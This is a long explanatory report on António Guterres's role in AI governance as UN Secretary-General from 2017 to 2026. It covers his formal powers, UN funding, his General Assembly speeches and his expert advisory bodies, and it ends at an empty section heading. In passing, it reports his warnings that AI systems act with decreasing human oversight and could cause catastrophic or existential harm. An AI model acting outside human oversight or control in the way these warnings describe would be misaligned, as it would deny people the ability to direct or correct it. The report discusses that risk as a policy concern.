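# António Guterres and the governance of artificial intelligence, 2017–2026

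## What a UN Secretary-General can do about AI

António Guterres is the ninth Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN). He comes from Lisbon, has a degree in engineering and served as prime minister of Portugal (UNRIC, the UN's regional information service, *UN Secretary-General Guterres sworn in for second term*). He ran the UN's refugee agency from June 2005 to December 2015 (United Nations, *António Guterres, Former Prime Minister of Portugal, High Commissioner for Refugees*) and became Secretary-General on 1 January 2017. The General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, gave him a second five-year term on 18 June 2021 (DW, *UN chief Guterres appointed for 2nd term*, 2021). That term ends on 31 December 2026.

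Artificial intelligence (AI) was a theme of António Guterres's first address to the UN General Assembly's annual general debate, in September 2017, and one of the main themes of his last, on 22 September 2026. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) called that farewell speech "no-nonsense". Between the two speeches, governments, companies and international bodies began to write rules for AI. People in the field call this work AI governance, a loose term that covers laws, technical standards, safety tests and voluntary promises, as well as the institutions that oversee them.

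### The powers of the office

The Secretary-General's formal powers are set out briefly in Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Article 97 makes him the UN's "chief administrative officer", appointed by the General Assembly on the recommendation of the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for peace and security. Article 98 requires him to act as chief officer in meetings of the main UN organs, carry out any other functions they give him, and report to the Assembly every year. Article 99 contains his one explicitly political power, which is to bring to the Council's attention any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. This wording isn't limited to wars, so he could use it if he thought an AI system dangerous enough. The Council would then decide whether to act.

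Two further articles protect his independence. Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government, and Article 101 lets him appoint the staff, under regulations that the Assembly sets. The Secretariat, the UN's executive arm, has more than 31,000 staff, according to *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

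Custom has added a good deal to the role the Charter gives the Secretary-General. Successive Secretaries-General have appointed expert commissions and panels, and Chesterman (2006), in *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office*, attributes part of the office's public voice to the standing of those experts and the force of their findings. Chesterman adds that the Charter also makes the Secretary-General a servant of the UN's political organs. On AI, Guterres could choose a group of experts and give them a question, as he did in 2018 and 2023, but he could not oblige any state to act on their answers.

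The Secretary-General can also bring people together. He chairs a board on which the heads of all UN funds, programmes and specialised agencies meet twice a year, according to the UN's account of the role, but this does not put him in command of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on technical standards, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, were both active on AI during Guterres's term, and each answers to its own governing bodies.

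Guterres used several of these tools in his speech opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for all states, in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called on companies to accept a child-safety pledge and to disclose the environmental footprint of their systems. He said more than 20 states had answered his invitation to nominate centres for a capacity-building network, meant to help countries, mostly poorer ones, gain the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI. He also said he would soon send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. These were all requests, invitations or proposals, so companies could ignore the pledge, states could decline to nominate centres, and the Assembly could leave the fund empty.

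The Secretary-General cannot legislate, tax or compel. Even inside the UN, he can reorganise some departments on his own authority, but larger reforms generally need the General Assembly's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

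The political limits are tighter than the legal ones. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in 2017 the United States blocked Guterres's choice of envoy to Libya, although the Charter leaves such appointments to him. In 2016 his predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, removed a Saudi-led coalition from a list of groups that had exploited children, after a threat to humanitarian funding. A Secretary-General who wants rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, is especially exposed to such pressure, because the United States is both the UN's largest assessed contributor and home to many of the companies that build those systems. Guterres has still been outspoken on AI. Critics complain that he has been more reluctant to condemn human rights abuses by powerful states, and warning about a technology probably carries less political risk for him than criticizing a government by name.

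### Resolutions, Council decisions and treaties

News reports often say that "the UN" has agreed something about AI. How much that matters depends on which of three instruments they mean.

The General Assembly cannot make a state regulate its AI companies, because its resolutions are only recommendations to governments. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets it discuss almost anything and recommend what states should do. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as the budget, need two-thirds. *UN General Assembly*, a short profile from Refworld, gives the usual view that the Assembly's decisions do not legally bind governments but carry the weight of world opinion. Within the UN, the Assembly has more direct power. Under Article 22 it can set up new bodies, such as a panel of scientists, and under Article 17 it approves the budget that pays their staff and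 divides the cost among the members.

The Security Council can bind states. Under Article 25 all members agree to carry out its decisions, and the Council may back them with economic sanctions or, in the last resort, force. Guterres said in January 2026 that the Council "stands alone" in its authority to act for all members on peace and security, according to UNifeed's *UN / RULE OF LAW* (2026). But under Article 27 a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each block a binding decision on AI. Procedural votes cannot be vetoed, which helps explain how the Council can debate a subject even when it cannot agree to act on it.

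A treaty binds only those that consent to it. Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty in force binds "the parties to it". According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an agreement is a treaty only if states or international organisations conclude it in writing, under international law, and intend it to create legal rights and duties. Its title doesn't determine whether it is binding. Diplomats often call a document a "declaration" to signal that it states aspirations, but some declarations are fully binding.

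Several steps separate a call for a treaty from a legal duty. States first negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. If they negotiate inside an international organisation, its main representative body usually adopts the text by resolution. Each state then decides whether to ratify the treaty (or to join later, by "accession"), and the treaty must enter into force. The General Assembly can therefore adopt a treaty that does not yet bind any government. The Secretary-General can ask for negotiations and lend them his staff, and he often acts as the official keeper of the finished document, but he has no vote at any stage. Guterres wants a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, but such a treaty would not bind the main military powers unless they joined it.

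### Assessed and voluntary funding

The UN's two main sources of money are assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues. The Assembly fixes each country's share, largely according to the size of its economy, and a state accepts the legal obligation to pay when it joins, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains. Voluntary contributions are gifts, and the donor very often decides what the UN may spend the money on.

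The UN system as a whole received $46.8 billion in voluntary contributions in 2024, or 68.4 percent of its income, compared with $13.8 billion in assessed contributions, according to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*. Donors had earmarked $41.4 billion of the voluntary money for particular purposes.

The regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat and the UN's core work, comes from assessed dues. For 2026 it is $3.45 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). The Secretary-General proposes the budget, an advisory committee examines it, and member states then bargain over it in the Assembly's budget committee. The 2026 budget is less than one percent of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, which Guterres told the Geneva meeting had approached half a trillion dollars.

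The UN cannot in practice force members to pay their dues. At the end of April 2026, members owed the regular budget nearly $2.8 billion, of which the United States owed about $2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*. By September the United States had paid $725 million of its debt. Under the Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears reach two full years of dues, but Human Rights Watch points out that a small part-payment is enough to avoid this. The 2026 budget was already 15 percent smaller than the previous one, with a 19 percent cut in staffing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

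A new AI body funded from the UN's regular budget has a claim on every member state's dues, though the money may arrive late or not at all. A body funded by donations can start quickly if donors like it, but it has to keep them interested.

### The main steps, 2017–2026

*From AI to 'killer robots'*, written by Johnson for the UN's news service, lists five milestones between 2017 and July 2026. The sequence below also includes the steps around them.

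| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | Guterres takes office. |
| September 2017 | He raises AI in his first address to the Assembly's general debate. |
| 2018 | He convenes the Panel on Digital Cooperation, an expert group on digital technology in general. |
| 2019 | The Panel on Digital Cooperation reports. |
| 18 June 2021 | The Assembly appoints him to a second term. |
| July 2023 | He asks states to conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. |
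| October 2023 | He appoints the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body issues its final report. |
| September 2024 | Member states adopt the Pact for the Future and, with it, the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI. |
| August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, on a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. |
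| June 2026 | The Scientific Panel warns that AI could cause catastrophic harm. |
| June 2026 | Guterres launches an initiative on the environmental footprint of AI companies. |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva. |
| Second half of 2026 | Guterres asks states to develop an AI risk management framework with independent oversight. |
| 22 September 2026 | He gives his last address to the general debate. |
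| 31 December 2026 | His second term ends. |

The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, after Guterres leaves office, and nobody yet knows who will be Secretary-General when it opens. As of November, the Security Council had held eight rounds of voting without a result, and officials were drafting plans in case the post fell vacant, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). Council members still had not agreed on a successor by 4 December, ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

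### What would count as a legacy

A Secretary-General cannot make law and has to influence AI governance through other people's decisions, so his influence is hard to measure and hard to separate from theirs. Guterres himself told the Geneva meeting that the ITU, UNESCO and other parts of the UN had worked on AI for years, and the agreements of 2024 and 2025 formally belong to the governments that adopted them.

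Six kinds of evidence, of unequal value, bear on what a Secretary-General can do about AI. Guterres's own words can show what he noticed, when, and what he asked for. The advice of his expert groups can show which ideas were proposed before governments took them up, so that a reader can trace which survived. Agreed texts and recorded votes show how much governments would accept in public, and which ones refused. The output of the new bodies can show whether decisions led to meetings, findings and staff. Funding shows how much governments and donors wanted this work once they had to pay for it. The conduct of states and companies is the best evidence that AI governance has changed anything, but it is also the hardest to credit to one man, since a government that passes an AI law or a company that tests its models more carefully usually has several reasons, which may not include a speech by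 Guterres.

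## What he said about AI from 2017 to August 2026

Guterres spoke about AI before he raised it in the General Assembly. On 7 June 2017, five months after taking office, he addressed a conference on the subject in a short recording, *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017). He mentioned his engineering background and listed concerns about jobs, privacy, cybersecurity and human rights. He said developing countries could gain from AI but also ran the highest risk of being left behind. He offered the UN as "a universal platform for discussion".

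That message already contained much of what he said over the next nine years. He did not yet mention the power of AI companies, the safety of children, AI's energy use or loss of control, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

### The 2017 address

Guterres's first speech to the general debate, on 19 September 2017, covered seven threats, starting with nuclear weapons. He put AI under the sixth, "the dark side of innovation", alongside cyberwar, the dark web and genetic engineering. He gave it two sentences in the English text, *We are a World in Pieces* (2017), saying that AI could boost development and transform lives but might also have a dramatic impact on labour markets, global security and the fabric of societies.

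Guterres said in this speech that traditional forms of regulation did not apply and that a new generation of regulation was necessary. He meant regulation for the whole group of technologies, including genetic engineering, and he neither proposed a rule for AI nor asked anyone to write one. He offered the UN as a forum where governments, businesses, academics and civil society could "discuss the way forward". UN News, the UN's news service, later described the speech as a call for AI rules, which is only partly right.

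Guterres spoke the AI passage in French. In the text as delivered, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), he refers to "la société mondiale" (world society) where the English version has "global security". The difference may be just a slip, but he quoted the English version in Geneva in July 2026 as proof of his foresight.

In *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2023) also said that only two other leaders had "even uttered the term" AI in 2017, and he repeated this in Geneva. He gave no source either time, so the claim rests on his word unless someone checks it against the UN General Debate Corpus, a collection of the speeches that countries make each September. If it is correct, it shows that he noticed AI early, but not that other leaders took it up because of him.

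### Nine September addresses

The general debate address is the one speech each year in which a Secretary-General has to choose which of the world's problems to raise, so it is a fair guide to how much AI mattered to Guterres at the time.

| Year | Danger he named | Remedy he asked for | Whom he asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Harm to labour markets, security and the fabric of societies | New thinking, ethics and regulation for new technologies in general, with the UN as a forum | Governments, businesses, academics, civil society |
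| 2018 | Disrupted jobs, disinformation, AI weapons and new arms races | Retraining, stronger social safety nets, cooperation through the UN | Mainly governments |
| 2019 | A "Great Fracture" between two powers with rival internets and AI capacities | One universal economic and legal system; nothing specific to AI | World leaders in general |
| 2020 | The Great Fracture again | Avoiding the split; nothing specific to AI | World leaders in general |
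| 2021 | Two divergent approaches to AI, misuse of personal data, autonomous weapons | Dialogue, human rights online, a ban on autonomous weapons | Governments |
| 2022 | Damage to information systems, the media and democracy | A "coalition of the world" on global problems; nothing specific to civilian AI | Governments |
| 2023 | Generative AI that people may be unable to control, disinformation, surveillance, rival AI strategies | A Global Digital Compact, new governance frameworks, talks on a possible global AI body | Governments, with companies and civil society |
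| 2024 | A few companies and individuals with unaccountable power, and a Great Fracture | A global approach to AI, worked out at the UN | Governments |
| 2025 | AI outrunning regulation and concentrated in a few hands, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, strain on energy and ecosystems | Universal guardrails, common standards, money for AI capacity in poorer countries | Governments and companies |

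In *Address to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2018) named climate change and the risks of new technology as the two challenges that had become most urgent over the previous year. He expected workers to need retraining on an unprecedented scale and thought governments might eventually have to consider a universal basic income. He called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant", a phrase he was still using in 2026.

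For the next three years, Guterres mostly mentioned AI as part of a broader concern about the world dividing into rival blocs. Guterres (2019) said in *Address of UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres to the UN General Assembly* that he feared the two largest economies would split the world in two, each with its own currency, trade rules, internet and AI capacities. He did not name the United States and China, and he conceded that the risk "may not yet be large". He wanted to keep a single universal system, which is a reasonable goal for diplomacy but offers no guidance on what to do about AI.

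In January 2020 he returned to technology itself, predicting that automation would displace tens of millions of jobs within a decade (UN News, 2020). By September the pandemic had displaced this topic. *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2020), published by UNRCCA, the UN's diplomacy centre for Central Asia, mentions AI only once, as part of the Great Fracture.

Guterres first made the power of companies a major theme in 2021, though he meant companies that ran digital platforms, not necessarily AI developers. In his speech to the General Assembly, published by UNRIC as *Discorso del Segretario Generale all’Assemblea Generale* (2021), he described a vast library of information about every person, which businesses use for profit and governments can use to manipulate their citizens. In the same passage, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons and admitted that there was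 no consensus on how to regulate these technologies.

Guterres gave AI one sentence in his September 2022 address to the General Assembly, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Its wording differs between two published versions. In the revised text, UNIS Vienna's *Address to the General Assembly* (2022), AI "can compromise" information systems, the media and democracy, while in UN Albania's *UN Secretary-General's Address to the 77th Session of General Assembly* it "is compromising" them. Guterres added that the world did not have "the beginnings of a global architecture" for any of the new technologies he had listed. This was an exaggeration, as ten months later he pointed the Security Council to two existing starting points, UNESCO's 2021 recommendations on AI ethics and a set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons from 2018–2019.

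In his first six addresses, Guterres made no specific proposal for governing civilian AI. His only firm demand about AI was a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The change in 2023

In June 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems had appeared, Guterres called the alarm bells over generative AI "deafening" at a press briefing on disinformation, according to the online magazine Impakter. He also said that generative AI must not distract people from the harm that digital platforms were already doing.

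A month later the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023) said in *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight, in First Debate* that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him. He also told the Council that he had said to the Assembly in 2017 that AI "would" have a dramatic impact, though the word he had used then was "may".

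The speech was far more detailed than his earlier statements on AI. He warned of terrorists, criminals and states using AI to cause mass death, of AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure and UN peacekeeping operations, and of deepfakes that could destabilise countries. He was also worried about malfunctioning systems and about AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. He attributed the warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" to the people who had built generative AI.

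He also explained why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public. AI tools could move around the world and leave little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical agents. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Later in the speech, he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency. His points are good, but they make that agency an awkward model, because its inspectors track nuclear material.

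He now made much more concrete requests of governments, asking them to write national strategies for responsible AI, negotiate norms for its military uses, and agree on a global framework for overseeing its use in counter-terrorism. He wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and human control of nuclear weapons in all circumstances. He also announced the group of experts that became the Advisory Body.

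In September 2023 he told the UN General Assembly that generative AI might lead humanity "into more danger than we can control". He immediately added that many digital dangers had already arrived, including mass surveillance and online hatred amplified by AI.

### From rival powers to powerful companies

Guterres's concerns about concentrated power changed more than any other part of his diagnosis. From 2019 to 2021 he worried about a Great Fracture between two rival states. By 2024 he was just as worried about companies. In his *Address to the General Assembly* (United Nations, 2024), he said that a handful of companies "and even individuals" had amassed enormous power over AI with little accountability.

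In December 2024, Guterres told ministers at the Security Council that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable, and he argued against separate AI blocs (Guterres, 2024). The United States had called the meeting, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was to chair it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent research group that follows the Council.

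His language became more personal in 2026. In January, presenting his last annual priorities in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2026) said the richest 500 people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in the previous year. He said the ultra-rich and their companies were "calling the shots like never before", and that AI was the plainest example. In February he told a summit hosted by the Indian government in Delhi that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

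In Delhi he also said he wanted a global fund of $3 billion to help poorer countries with skills, data and computing power. He called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the very largest companies, those with revenue above $300 billion. In the *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate* the previous September, he had spoken only of "voluntary financing options". He had expressed concern about developing countries since his first message in June 2017, almost nine years before he named a sum.

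### Energy, children and control

For most of his term, Guterres described AI as a way to help the climate. In July 2023 he wanted it to "supercharge climate action". He did not mention its potential environmental harm in his Assembly addresses until September 2025, when he said that these technologies could drain energy, strain ecosystems and intensify the race for critical minerals. In July 2026 he told the Geneva meeting that data centres could use more electricity by 2030 than all but five countries. It is a little surprising that he raised these harms so late, since climate had been one of his main subjects since 2017.

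Guterres turned to children later still. In January 2026 he asked how to protect them from "the tyranny of the algorithm", but didn't offer an answer. Six months later, in Geneva, he devoted one of the longest passages of his speech to them. He compared AI with medicines and toys, which must pass safety tests before a child can have them, and described chatbots posing as friends and steering children toward self-harm. On this basis, he asked companies to accept a child-safety pledge.

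The idea of control goes back further in his speeches, and he first applied it to weapons. In 2018 he was worried about machines that choose their own targets, and in 2023 he extended the point to nuclear weapons. In December 2024 he told the Security Council that humanity's fate must never be left to "the 'black box' of an algorithm". The columnist Gyan Pathak quotes this line in *Humanity needs urgent Protection from Onslaught AI* and connects it with decisions on the use of force. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reports that he made nearly the same point to the Council in September 2025 and added that the window for shaping AI was closing.

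He applied the idea to civilian AI at any length only in Geneva, in July 2026. He said that AI systems were no longer tools waiting for instructions, but were writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. He said existing institutions were "not ready for machines that decide". This comes close to a warning about loss of control, but he did not say that people might be unable to stop such a system. He summed up the science in three warnings, about speed, power and truth. He did not include catastrophic harm, which the Scientific Panel had warned of the month before.

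### Geneva and Shanghai

Guterres gave two major speeches on AI in July 2026, eleven days apart. At the UN's own meeting in Geneva, his four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The red lines were about human rights. He said machines could inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but a human had to make those decisions and answer for them. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He also warned that a machine-made lie could now be as persuasive as the truth, and he repeated his call for a ban on "killer robots".

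On 17 July, at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Guterres cut the priorities to three: capacity, safety and sustainability (Guterres, 2026, press release *Secretary-General*). He still demanded human control over life-and-death decisions and asked for common approaches to testing, but he did not mention frontier systems, disinformation or the weapons ban. He praised President Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance, called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success", and cited the country's rules on renewable power for data centres as an example to other governments.

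Guterres praised China and called WAICO, its new organisation for cooperation on AI, a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. Visiting dignitaries usually compliment their hosts, and he had congratulated India on its leadership when he was in Delhi. He also had a substantive reason for praising China, since poorer countries can adapt open models without asking an American company for permission. But the praise was in tension with his earlier statements. He had told the General Assembly in 2024 that the global debate on AI "happens here, or it does not happen", and since 2019 he had warned about two powers, one of them China, building separate AI systems.

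Guterres's most consistent position was that states should use the UN to work together on AI. In 2017 he said the UN stood ready to serve as a forum, and in 2018 he urged states to use it as a platform. In 2023 he said it was ready to host talks on a new body, and in 2025 he presented the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as "two new pillars of a shared architecture". He also nearly always mentioned AI's benefits alongside its dangers. In Geneva he said AI could be the great equalizer of the century, and described a patient in a rural clinic whose scan is read in minutes.

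### Alarm and vagueness

Guterres's speeches could be criticized as alarmist. In 2024 he called AI an "existential" threat, which in debates about AI usually means one that could cause human extinction or permanent collapse. The harms he described were conflict, inequality, manipulation and a divided internet, which are serious but mostly not existential in that sense. He also often uses similarly alarming language about other subjects. He told the General Assembly in 2021 that the world was on the edge of an abyss, and in 2023 that it was becoming unhinged. A listener could fairly conclude that his warnings about AI are weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

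Part of this charge is wrong. In 2023 he attributed the talk of existential risk to AI's developers, and he twice insisted that present harms should not be forgotten. His concern was also consistent with the industry's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned the same Council meeting that AI threatened peace and global stability because people could misuse it and it was unpredictable, according to a summary by the Canadian research institute IISD, *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* (2023).

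Guterres is more fairly criticised for vagueness. He repeatedly called for "guardrails" without specifying what they would forbid. In 2025 he demanded that nobody deploy a system without "transparency, safety, and accountability", but did not explain who would judge whether a system had met that standard. His office partly explains this, because a Secretary-General who publishes a draft law may annoy the governments that would have to adopt it. By 2026 some of his requests were precise enough to check, such as $3 billion for the fund, renewable power for every data centre by 2030, and a weapons treaty by the end of the year. He remained least precise about frontier AI, for which he requested "common baselines" in Geneva without specifying a threshold or an inspector.

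### Speeches as evidence of influence

Guterres mentioned AI early but was slow to ask for anything specific. He paid much more attention to it after ChatGPT's release, as almost everyone did, so on civilian AI he was reacting to events at least as much as anticipating them. His record is stronger on autonomous weapons, on which he had taken a clear position by 2018.

The speeches are poor evidence that he changed anyone's mind. Member states initiated all three Security Council meetings (the United Kingdom in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025), and Guterres was an invited speaker at each. The IISD summary notes that many Council members called for an international framework in July 2023, but he had begun by welcoming proposals that some of those governments had already made.

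In the general debate of September 2024, other leaders who spoke after Guterres also called for responsible governance of AI, and Brazil warned against "knowledge oligopolies", according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79*. Leaders generally arrive with a prepared text, so they were more likely responding to the same developments as Guterres than echoing his remarks about a handful of companies.

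A more useful test is whether governments later adopted a text that included something he had asked for by name. There is very little to trace before 2023. In September 2023 he told the Assembly that the world "urgently" needed a Global Digital Compact, and governments adopted one a year later. But he said in the same speech that member states would decide how to move forward on it, and its contents depended on their negotiations and the advice they received.

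## What his expert groups advised

Some of the advice available to governments in 2024 came from experts Guterres had chosen. He appointed the Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018 and the Advisory Body in 2023, and published his own plan in between. The problems they identified in AI governance hardly changed over those years. The proposals became much more detailed, but neither group recommended an institution with power over governments or companies.

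### The Panel on Digital Cooperation

Guterres set up the Panel in July 2018 with about 20 members from governments, business, universities and civil society. Its chairs were Melinda Gates, of the Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Besides AI, the Panel covered subjects such as internet access, privacy and cybersecurity. Its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), has only one recommendation specifically on AI.

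The Panel wanted engineers to design autonomous systems so that people could explain their decisions, and it wanted humans to remain accountable for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check whether systems met engineering and ethical standards, which governments, companies and others would write together. The Panel also said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Guterres summarised this advice in his 2020 report to the General Assembly and noted that the last point matched his own call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He had made that call by 2018, so the Panel was supporting a view he already held.

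The demand for explanations has been hard to meet. Five years later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, stated that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs.

The Panel also suggested three models for international cooperation on digital issues. The "Internet Governance Forum Plus" would strengthen a UN forum that meets every year to discuss internet policy but cannot make decisions. Under the "distributed co-governance architecture", networks of experts, companies and officials would write norms for particular problems, and governments could choose whether to adopt them. The "digital commons architecture" would treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource, much as states treat outer space, and develop norms for looking after it.

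By 2020 the Forum model had the most support, probably because it required the least from governments. Guterres backed several improvements to the Forum, including a narrower agenda, a session for ministers or members of parliament, and better fundraising. He said some states were considering a trial of the distributed model at national or regional level, but none of these steps created an institution specifically for AI.

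### The 2020 Roadmap and the long wait

Guterres responded to the Panel with the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, issued on 11 June 2020. He identified three problems with existing work on AI: developing countries were largely absent from the main discussions, more than 160 sets of ethical principles had no common platform to connect them, and many governments lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. He said he intended to create an advisory body on global AI cooperation to address these problems.

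Guterres launched the AI advisory body on 26 October 2023, 40 months after promising it. The delay probably had more to do with priorities and staffing than with any dispute over the idea. The promise was fairly weak. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*, an analysis that ranks Guterres's pledges by strength of commitment, lists the AI body below a coalition on digital inclusion, a technology envoy and a network for digital training. The work also fell to the envoy's office, according to an undated ITU page on the planned body. Guterres had hoped to appoint an envoy in 2021, but Amandeep Singh Gill, who eventually set up the group, took the job only in 2022, according to the news site Dandaro Online.

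ChatGPT came out only months later. When Guterres launched the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2023, he pointed to the past year's "extraordinary advance" in AI and described watching a video of himself speaking flawless Chinese, which he does not speak (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Generative AI probably made a low-ranking promise urgent.

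In 2020 Guterres planned a standing forum of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, which would exchange good practice as well as advise him. In 2023 he instead appointed individuals, for an initial year, to write recommendations. They could agree on a text without clearing it with their governments, but their agreement did not commit their governments to anything.

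### Who sat on the Advisory Body

The original call was for up to 32 experts, according to the UN's page on the *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (United Nations). Guterres appointed 39, counting Gill, from 33 countries. He chose them from nominations by governments and a public call for candidates. The UN's web page *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations) puts the number of nominations at over 2,000, while the body's draft slides mention more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries.

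The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who ran digital policy in the Spanish government. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI. Guterres presented several members to the press at Davos, including Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*).

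An obvious objection is that some of these people were advising on rules for their own employers. The group's terms of reference strengthen that objection, because they required it to "fully respect" industry's prerogatives in AI governance, alongside those of countries and regions. Under the same terms, donors would pay for the group's work, not the regular UN budget.

The formal answer to this objection is that members served in a personal capacity. A better answer is that the group also included critics of the industry, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Its final report also isn't particularly favourable to technology companies. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that nobody could justify the concentration of decision-making in the technology sector, and that societies could not leave AI to "the whims of markets alone". Still, none of its seven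 recommendations would oblige a company to do anything. The company members may have influenced this, but governments' reluctance to create a strong new organisation would explain it just as well.

The Advisory Body consulted widely for a group with one year to work. It held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts on subjects such as children, health and the future of work. It also received over 250 written submissions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Its list of 47 consultation events in 2024 includes a visit to China, a visit to Silicon Valley and a meeting at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. However, the list labels 15 of the events as European and only two as African, although one of the European events was a dialogue with the African Union. This balance is awkward because the Advisory Body itself complained that much of the global South had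 no voice in AI governance.

### The interim report

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after its launch. The report opens with AI's potential for good, such as aiding scientific discovery and the shift to a greener economy (UN AI Advisory Body, *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, 2023). It mainly proposed that any international arrangement should perform seven functions, including scanning the horizon for risks and supporting cooperation on data, computing power and talent, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023).

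The group started with functions, which let it postpone the more divisive question of whether to create a new organisation. The group also set out five guiding principles, including that AI should benefit everyone and that governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

The interim report may have mattered more to governments than the final one. The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024), only three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators could have drawn on the interim report and on the group's briefings for member states, but they could hardly have used the final report, because they had almost finished when it appeared. Guterres simplified this history when he said in Geneva in July 2026 that his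 Advisory Body had called in 2023 for the world to govern AI together and that the agreements of 2024 then gave the UN its mandate.

### How many countries were left out

The Advisory Body's final report described three gaps in AI governance. Many countries had no voice in it (representation), initiatives did not fit together (coordination), and promises did not lead to action (implementation). These resemble the three problems Guterres had listed in 2020. The similarity could mean that he had been right, or that the group largely confirmed the views of the man who had appointed it.

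The best evidence for the gap in representation is a count of countries by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, dating from 2019 to 2024, and checked which countries had endorsed each or helped to draft it. The sample included principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

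Seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, and 118 took part in none. Almost all of the 118 were in the global South: 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One was in Eastern Europe, and none were in the group of western European countries and their close partners.

The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the members of the G7, and because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, no other country could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more useful because this doesn't affect it. However, the count excludes regional initiatives and UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Some of the 118 might therefore have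 taken part in other AI diplomacy, but not in the agreements that the richest countries were making.

### What the experts feared

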